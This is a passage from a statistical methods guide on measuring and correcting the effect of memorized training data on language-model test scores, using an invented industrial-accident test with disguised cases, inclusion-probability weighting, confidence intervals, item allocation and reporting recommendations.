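| Obscure accidents | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Gap | 40 points | 25 points | 15 points |

The 3 points lost on obscure accidents measure how much harder the disguise makes the task. The other 15 of the 18 points lost on famous accidents are the estimate of what memory added. With $a$ for accuracy on the original cases and $a'$ on the disguised ones, the estimate is

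$$m = (a_F - a'_F) - (a_O - a'_O) = 18 - 3 = 15$$

where $F$ stands for famous and $O$ for obscure. The remaining 25 points of the original gap come from other differences, such as fuller evidence and more reliable answer keys for famous accidents, and from any memory that survived the disguise.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | If it's false |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognize the disguised famous accidents | Memory still helps on them, so 15 points is too low |
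| The model remembers nothing about the obscure accidents | Part of the 3-point loss is memory, so 15 points is too low |
| The disguise makes both kinds of accident harder by the same number of points | The estimate could be too high or too low |
| The disguise adds no misleading associations to famous accidents alone | The loss from those associations counts as memory, so 15 points is too high |

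Nobody can check the assumption of equal difficulty directly, but the tester can recalculate the result under other assumptions. If the disguise instead removes the same proportion of correct answers in both groups, 6%, then difficulty alone would lower accuracy on famous accidents from 90% to 84.6%, leaving 12.6 points for memory. If the disguise lowers the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both groups, difficulty accounts for only 1.1 points on famous accidents and memory for 16.9. The conclusion that memory helped holds under all three assumptions.

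Small samples are a bigger problem. Suppose the disguise also turns a few wrong answers into right ones. With 100 famous and 100 obscure accidents, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 11 points. With the 36 famous and 80 obscure accidents from the earlier draw, it would be about 16 points, so the data would be compatible with no memory effect.

Testing several disguised versions of each case can reduce error from wording or from chance variation between runs, but not error from having few cases. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents traded stocks identified by their real names or by aliases. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the aliases, produced returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

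The unfamiliar cases should be ones the model can't remember, because they come from after its cutoff or because it failed the recall probes on them. The familiar cases need checking too. Jia used a version of the lookahead propensity to find the last month for which each model still recalled the direction of the market. For five of the seven models with an official cutoff, that month came three to eight months before the cutoff. A tester who chose "familiar" cases from just before the official cutoff might include many that the model doesn't remember, and so underestimate the effect of memory.

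### The objection from finance

Finance researchers have disguised companies for several years to stop models from recalling what happened to them. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed removing company names from news stories for this purpose, and noted that general knowledge of a company can also distract a model from the story. Removing the name can therefore improve some answers and worsen others, and comparing scores shows only the net effect.

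A more serious objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that anonymization can destroy useful information. Their example is a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer, this suggests deeper trouble, but at a profitable technology company it may be a sign of sensible cost control. Once the name and the number are removed, the two announcements look the same. People knew at the time that the retailer was struggling, so using that knowledge isn't cheating.

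They measured this loss with 2,488 transcripts from after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini read each one and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. When the model read the original text, an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The difference was 4.7 points for text with placeholders and 4.9 for the masked and paraphrased version. The model can't have remembered these downgrades, so the loss of about a fifth must have some other cause.

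The estimates predicted downgrades no better for transcripts from the year before the cutoff than for transcripts from after it, whether or not the text was anonymized, so there was no sign that memory had helped. If the researchers had tested only the older transcripts, they could have mistaken the whole loss from anonymizing for the removal of bias.

This is a strong argument against treating every drop in score as evidence of memory, but it doesn't make disguises useless. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that evaluators can measure how much a disguise itself lowers scores by applying it to cases the model can't remember. In the invented example, the 3-point loss on obscure accidents measures this effect.

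Their results also suggest what to preserve. Keeping only the numbers raised the figure from 4.7 to 5.8 points, and so did keeping only the names of people and organizations. Keeping only place names raised it to just 4.9. For accidents, this suggests hiding the location first and replacing a company's name with a short description, such as "a small operator that had recently cut its maintenance staff", if the description matters to the diagnosis and doesn't identify the case.

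To find the transcripts that a disguise damaged most, Wu and colleagues compared the model's estimates from the two versions. They put both sets of estimates on a standard scale, divided the anonymized estimate $A$ by the correlation $\rho$ between the sets, and subtracted the original estimate $R$:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{A}{\rho} - R\right|$$

When the gap was one standard deviation larger than average, the link between the anonymized estimate and actual downgrades was 37% weaker for placeholders and 24% weaker for the other method. Accident testers can use the same kind of gap to decide which disguised cases an expert should check first. This works best on unfamiliar cases, because a large gap on a famous case may only mean that the disguise kept the model from recalling it.

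### A test with deliberate contamination

Testers seldom know what a model has memorized, so they can't be sure whether a disguise worked. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026) solved this problem by training three small open models on the test itself, which presents 42 vulnerabilities in Rust programs as 173 pieces of code. Models have to determine whether each piece is vulnerable and, if so, identify the lines at fault.

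After the training, the models' F1 scores for finding the faulty lines rose by 47 to 72 points. The researchers then changed the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and rewriting loops. This disguise removed almost the entire gain for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose score had risen from 6.3 to 78.7 and fell back to 7.5 on the changed code.

However, the models may still have recognized the code. The changes move many of the faulty lines, so a model that repeats the old line numbers will be wrong even if it has memorized the vulnerability. The yes-or-no question of whether a piece of code is vulnerable doesn't depend on line numbers. On the original code, the trained Qwen2.5-Coder answered that question correctly every time, compared with 53% before training. It was still right every time after another set of changes, which added misleading comments and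 names. Two models trained on the test kept high scores on the yes-or-no question even where their scores for finding the faulty lines collapsed.

A disguise can work for one question about a case and fail for another. In a test based on a famous accident, renaming the equipment might stop a model from recalling the serial number of the failed valve, but not from recalling that a valve was to blame. Any check of whether the model recognizes the case should therefore require the same kind of answer as the test.

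For four leading models that had received no such training, the average F1 score for finding lines fell by only 0.5 points on the neutrally changed code, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 2.3. This gives no clear sign that memory had raised their scores, though Gemini 3.1 Pro once cited the identifier of a known vulnerability that the prompt had not mentioned.

The misleading comments and names lowered the four models' average by 5.6 points, so replacement details in a disguised case should be neutral. If a tester renames the failed component "the certified backup valve", the model may rule it out because of the name, and the lower score would look as if it came from the model no longer recognizing the case.

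## Correct the score and report it

After a model has answered the questions, the tester can still change how much each case counts toward the score. If the test has too many famous cases, each of them should count for less.

### Weight cases by their chance of inclusion

Survey statisticians have a standard way to do this, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced. Let $N$ be the number of cases in the target population, $\pi_i$ the inclusion probability of case $i$, and $y_i$ the model's result on it, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The estimated accuracy is

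$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in \text{test}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

In the draw from a register of 4,000 accidents, an obscure accident had an inclusion probability of about 0.022, or 1 in 45. Each obscure accident in the test is therefore counted 45 times, to represent itself and 44 others that were not drawn.

This works because, over many draws of the test, case $i$ appears in a fraction $\pi_i$ of them and adds $y_i/\pi_i$ each time, so it adds $y_i$ on average. The sum over all cases therefore averages to the number the model would get right in the whole population. This holds regardless of which cases are hard or which ones the model has memorized.

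Often the tester knows only the ratios between inclusion probabilities. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ solves this:

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} 1/\pi_i}$$

For example, if four filters together pass severe incidents at 400 times the rate of minor ones, each minor incident in the test should count 400 times as much as a severe one.

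If the tester draws $n_s$ of the $N_s$ cases in a stratum at random, each has an inclusion probability of $n_s/N_s$. The estimate then simplifies to the sum of $p_s a_s$ over the strata, the calculation that turned a raw score of 80% into 52.2%. A tester who knows the population shares can use this formula even for a test compiled from news stories, if the test cases are typical of their strata.

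The shares don't need to be very accurate. If moderately reported accidents made up 29% of the population instead of 9%, and obscure ones 70% instead of 90%, the weighted score would rise by only 4 points, because the model's accuracy differs by 20 points between the two groups.

Estimating inclusion probabilities from the characteristics of the cases is riskier. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested this approach where the true figure was known. It measured how faithfully a model follows its written reasoning, using only problems the model had answered correctly, and then tried to recover the figure for all problems. It estimated each problem's chance of a correct answer from its number of steps and weighted the problem by the inverse of that chance. The weighted estimate was 56.4%, but the true figure was 50.7%, so weighting had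 removed only 23% of the original error. A more flexible estimate removed 34%. Correct and incorrect answers evidently differed in more than the number of steps. A test about accidents would have the same problem if the tester had also chosen the cases with the clearest causes but estimated the weights only from page views.

### How precise the weighted score is

The weighted score has a standard error of

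$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_s p_s^2 \, \frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}}$$

For the invented accident test, the corrected score has a standard error of about 10 points. More than 99% of the variance comes from the 20 obscure items, which carry 90% of the weight. The raw score has a standard error of only about 3 points, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

The effective sample size is the number of items in a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Here it is 0.522 × 0.478 / 0.101², or about 25, although the test has 200 items. The ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one, 8 in this case, is called the design effect.

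A shortcut by the statistician Leslie Kish uses only the weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Kish's formula also gives about 25 here, but it can be badly wrong when the weights are related to the results. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) gives the example of a survey that oversampled mental health organizations with more beds. Kish's formula put the design effect at 6.3, which would make the survey much less precise than a simple random sample. A formula that also used the organizations' spending, the quantity of interest, put it at 0.71, which would make the survey more precise. A tester who has separate scores for each stratum can use the standard error formula instead.

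Asking several questions about the same accident also reduces precision, because a model that has memorized accounts of the accident may get them all right. If each accident has $k$ questions and results on questions about the same accident have correlation $\rho$, the design effect is $1 + \rho(k-1)$. With four questions per accident and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 questions give about as much precision as 105 independent ones. This loss adds to the one from weighting.

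The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that it contained the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets 18 of 20 items right, this interval runs from 77% to 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has no width at all. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

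$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for a perfect score. For the weighted score, using the effective sample size as $n$ gives an approximate interval. A weighted score of 52.2% with an effective sample size of 25 has an interval of 34% to 70%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using another common method, the bootstrap, for small tests. The bootstrap resamples the results many times. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible minimum for a stratum.

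Arawjo also warns against treating a language model's grades as correct, even if they usually agree with people's. In a test built from past cases, the grader may have read about the famous ones too, so its errors could differ between strata. To correct for this, evaluators can have people grade a random sample of answers in each stratum and subtract the average difference between the grader's scores and theirs. If the grader accepts 56% of the answers about obscure accidents, and its acceptance rate on the sample is 4 percentage points higher than people's, the corrected score is 52%. The interval must also include the uncertainty in those 4 points.

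Some testers will want scores for each type of accident within each stratum, which can leave only a few items per group. Kawano and colleagues combine each group's own score with a prediction from a regression fitted to all the groups. The group's own score gets the weight

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

where $d$ is the square of its standard error and $\sigma$ measures how far groups typically lie from the prediction. Suppose the model scores 30% on obscure toxic releases, with a standard error of 10 points, and the regression predicts 50%. If groups also typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, both numbers get equal weight and the estimate is 40%. The regression has to include prominence, or it will pull the scores for obscure groups towards those for famous ones.

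### Put the items where the weight is

A tester who can still add or replace items will gain far more from that than from any formula. These are the results for four ways to divide 200 items, with the same accuracies as before:

| Famous / moderate / obscure items | Standard error of weighted score | Effective sample size | 95% margin on the famous–obscure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 60 / 20 | 10.1 points | 25 | 23 points |
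| 67 / 67 / 66 | 5.6 points | 81 | 14 points |
| 20 / 30 / 150 | 3.75 points | 177 | 15 points |
| 2 / 18 / 180 | 3.5 points | 204 | 42 points |

The last row matches the population's mix and gives the most precise average, but it includes only two famous accidents, which is too few to measure how the model does on them. Drawing 20, 30 and 150 items is a good compromise. The average is almost as precise, and the estimate of the gap between famous and obscure accidents is almost as precise as with equal groups.

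If only the average matters, the best allocation is the one Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies to AI evaluation. It makes the number of items in each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its results. For right-or-wrong items, a stratum with accuracy $a_s$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a_s(1-a_s)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.46 at 70%. Neyman's allocation therefore differs little from proportional allocation unless the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong in a large stratum.

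Since nobody knows the accuracies beforehand, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with a pilot of ten items per stratum. It adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each pilot result, so that ten out of ten doesn't imply a standard deviation of zero, then allocates the remaining items among the strata using Neyman's rule. If the model answered 10 famous, 7 moderately reported and 5 obscure pilot items correctly, the accident test would end up with about 11, 24 and 165 items in those strata.

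Such refinements help modestly. On a general knowledge test, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that proportional allocation cut the squared error of simple random sampling by 9%, and an approximation to Neyman's rule cut it by 16%. For a test that started with 120 famous cases instead of a random sample, moving most of the items to the obscure stratum cuts the squared error by 86%.

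### What no weight can recover

Weighting can't represent cases that had no chance of inclusion, since they would need an infinite weight. Judging by the rejection rates in the register draw, only about 1,764 of the 4,000 accidents had an established cause and could have entered the test.

Suppose the model has the usual accuracies on these usable accidents. It would get 954 of them right, which is 54% of the usable accidents but only 24% of the register. Its accuracy over the whole register could be anywhere from 24%, if it got all the other accidents wrong, to 80%, if it got them all right. The figure of 52.2% lies between these limits and depends on the assumption that the unusable accidents in each stratum are like the usable ones.

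The simplest remedy is to report the score only as accuracy on accidents with an established cause. If the excluded accidents matter, the tester can take a random sample of them and pay experts to work out the causes. Li suggests labelling such a sample when testing which of two models is better, because the sample may only have to rule out a difference large enough to reverse the ranking.

Filtering items by models' answers creates a different problem, which weighting by prominence doesn't correct. If a tester removes every item that most of a panel of models solved, for instance, each panel member's successes help to remove items, so its score on the remaining ones falls. On the coding test BigCodeBench, Li found that taking part in a random panel of eight lowered a model's score by about 4 points, compared with 0.4 points in a panel of 96.

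Weighting also does not remove any gain in the score from memory within each stratum. To estimate accuracy on new cases, the tester needs either a comparison with disguised cases or a model of how accuracy depends on exposure.

### Fit a curve of accuracy against exposure

Instead of dividing cases into strata, the tester can fit a logistic curve to all of them. Let $x = \log_{10}(1 + \text{documents})$ be the exposure of a case and $d$ its difficulty, with zero for an average case. The chance $P$ of a correct answer is

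$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta x - \gamma d$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which keeps $P$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the fit gives an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.2 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.5. For cases of average difficulty, the predictions are:

| Documents about the case | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 45% | 58% | 69% | 79% | 86% |

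Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.65. The prediction at zero, 45%, is the estimated accuracy on a case of average difficulty that nobody has written about.

A slope of 0.5 is realistic for factual recall. The accuracies that Kandpal and colleagues measured for BLOOM-176B imply a slope of at least 0.43. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted a similar curve to the accuracy of 3,661 references that 16 models produced on 24 topics, and found a slope of 0.46 for topic frequency. The paper reports a standard error of 0.04 but notes that this was calculated as if the 384 combinations of model and topic were independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The slope could be much smaller for diagnosis from supplied evidence.

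#### Difficulty

Without the difficulty term, the curve's slope includes the effect of anything else that varies with exposure. Suppose famous accidents are easier to diagnose because their investigations were more thorough, and this alone raises the log odds by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in documents. A fit that ignores difficulty would still give a slope of about 0.5, but only 0.3 of it would come from exposure. The estimated effect of 10,000 documents would be a 41-point rise in accuracy, from 45% to 86%, when the real effect was 28 points. If famous accidents are harder to diagnose, the curve understates the effect of exposure.

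The measure of difficulty must not come from language models. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty from the results of many language models, 22 in its example. This is useful for finding faulty questions. But if all 22 were trained on accounts of the same famous accidents, questions about those accidents will look easy, and adjusting for this estimate would remove the effect the tester is trying to measure.

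Experts' success on disguised versions of the cases is a better measure, though people and models don't always find the same things hard. On a test of graduate-level science questions, NIST found that the difficulty assigned by question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty for models. Some confounding will probably remain with any measure. In multiple-choice tests, the familiarity of the answers adds more confounding. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the correct option was often less well known than the wrong ones.

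A single document count is too crude when the press first blamed one cause and investigators later established another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studied questions with two competing accounts and entered the number of documents supporting each as separate terms in a regression. Someone testing a model on accidents can do the same, counting documents that give the official cause separately from those that give the early, mistaken one. The paper notes that its coefficients describe associations, not causal effects, and the same applies to any such curve fitted to existing cases.

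#### The prediction at zero

The prediction at zero matters most and is usually based on the least data. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because a count of zero was probably a linking error, so their curve can't show accuracy at zero.

If every case in a test has at least 100 documents, predicting accuracy at zero documents means extrapolating across two factors of ten. Even if accuracy at 100 documents were known to be 69%, slopes from 0.3 to 0.7 would put accuracy at zero anywhere from 55% down to 35%. The shape of the curve may also be wrong. If a model retains nothing about a case until it has read 100 documents, its accuracy would be the same at zero as at 100.

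The remedy is to include cases the model has had no exposure to, such as incidents after its training cutoff, and to check whether the curve fitted to the other cases predicts the model's accuracy on these. Obscure cases with a count of zero are less suitable because the search may have missed documents about them.

Estimating the slope also requires a wide range of exposure. With 200 cases spread evenly between zero and 10,000 documents on the logarithmic scale, the slope's standard error is about 0.14. It rises to about 0.35 if the cases are spread between 1,000 and 100,000 documents, and a slope of 0.5 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. Adding the difficulty term increases both standard errors.

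### Rankings can reverse

Suppose model A is right about 95% of famous cases and 45% of obscure ones, and model B about 80% and 60%. Which one is ahead depends on the mix:

| Share of famous cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 76% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 61% |

With $L_F$ for A's lead on famous cases and $L_O$ for B's lead on obscure ones, the models tie when the share of famous cases is

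$$f^* = \frac{L_O}{L_F + L_O} = \frac{15}{15 + 15} = 50\%$$

A tester choosing between the two models therefore only needs to know whether the population share is above or below 50%, not its exact value. If one model leads in both strata, it leads under any mix of them.

Real models can show this pattern. In Giordano and Razniewski's results, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than DeepSeek V3.2 on popular subjects and slightly worse on obscure ones. With the accident test's mix of 60%, 30% and 10%, GPT-5.4 would lead 34.2% to 32.7%. With the population's mix of 1%, 9% and 90%, DeepSeek would lead 26.6% to 24.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek also made more mistakes on obscure subjects, where about 51% of its statements were correct, compared with 76% of GPT-5.4's.

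Most rankings are more stable than this. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored several benchmarks using only the half of the items that worked most similarly for different model families, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of the comparisons between families reversed. Among nearly tied models, however, about a third of the comparisons on one benchmark reversed, roughly as many as with a random selection of items. Li compared SWE-bench Verified with the larger set of human-reviewed coding tasks it came from and found that only 2 of 276 pairs of systems changed order, no more than random selection would produce.

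First place changes more easily because the leading models often have similar scores. *BenchScope* (2026) combined six benchmarks with 10,000 random sets of weights, and the top model changed in 38% of them. None of these studies changed the mix of famous and obscure cases, which could matter more if models differ greatly in how much they remember.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) recommends declaring the intended mix of easy and hard items and measuring how far the benchmark departs from it. The same approach works for prominence. The tester can state the population shares before running the test and publish the ranking under several plausible sets of shares.

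Before reporting a reversal, the tester should check that both leads are real. If only 20 of 100 items are obscure, B's 15-point lead on them has a margin of error of about 31 points. With 200 obscure items, the margin would be about 10 points, or smaller if the two models tend to miss the same items. Because both models answer the same questions, the tester should compare their scores item by item.

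### What to report

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. General reporting formats exist, such as the one in *EvalCards* (2025), but guidance often leaves out the questions that matter here. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build a test or how to interpret its results.

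The report should state whether the score is what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions the test includes. It doesn't account for a tester choosing mostly famous cases, so a claim about all similar questions has to be justified by how the tester selected the cases.

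The tester should also publish the result for each item, along with its stratum, its exposure and the reasons for rejecting other candidates. Readers interested in a different population can then reweight the results. If the items can't be public, the tester can still publish the results under anonymous case numbers.

The checklist shows what a report on the original 200-item accident test could contain. The recall results and the numbers of candidates are also invented.

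| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | American industrial accidents from 2005 to 2024 that injured someone or stopped production |
| Sampling frame | News archives and official investigation reports. 340 candidates, of which 140 were rejected, mostly for lack of an established cause |
| Exposure measure | Wikipedia page views up to the training cutoff, checked against document counts in an open corpus |
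| Population shares | 1% famous, 9% moderately reported, 90% obscure, estimated from a regulator's register |
| Recall results | Official cause stated from the name alone for 54 of 120 famous, 9 of 60 moderately reported and 0 of 20 obscure accidents, and for 0 of 30 post-cutoff controls |
| Scores by stratum, with 95% intervals | Famous 90% (83% to 94%), moderately reported 70% (57% to 80%), obscure 50% (30% to 70%) |
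| Overall scores | Raw 80%, weighted 52% (34% to 70%), with an effective sample size of 25 |
| Claim supported | Given an edited description, the model identifies the cause of roughly half of past accidents with an established cause, if the test cases are typical of their strata |
| Claims not supported | Accuracy on new accidents, accuracy on accidents without an established cause, and any ranking against a model with a similar weighted score |
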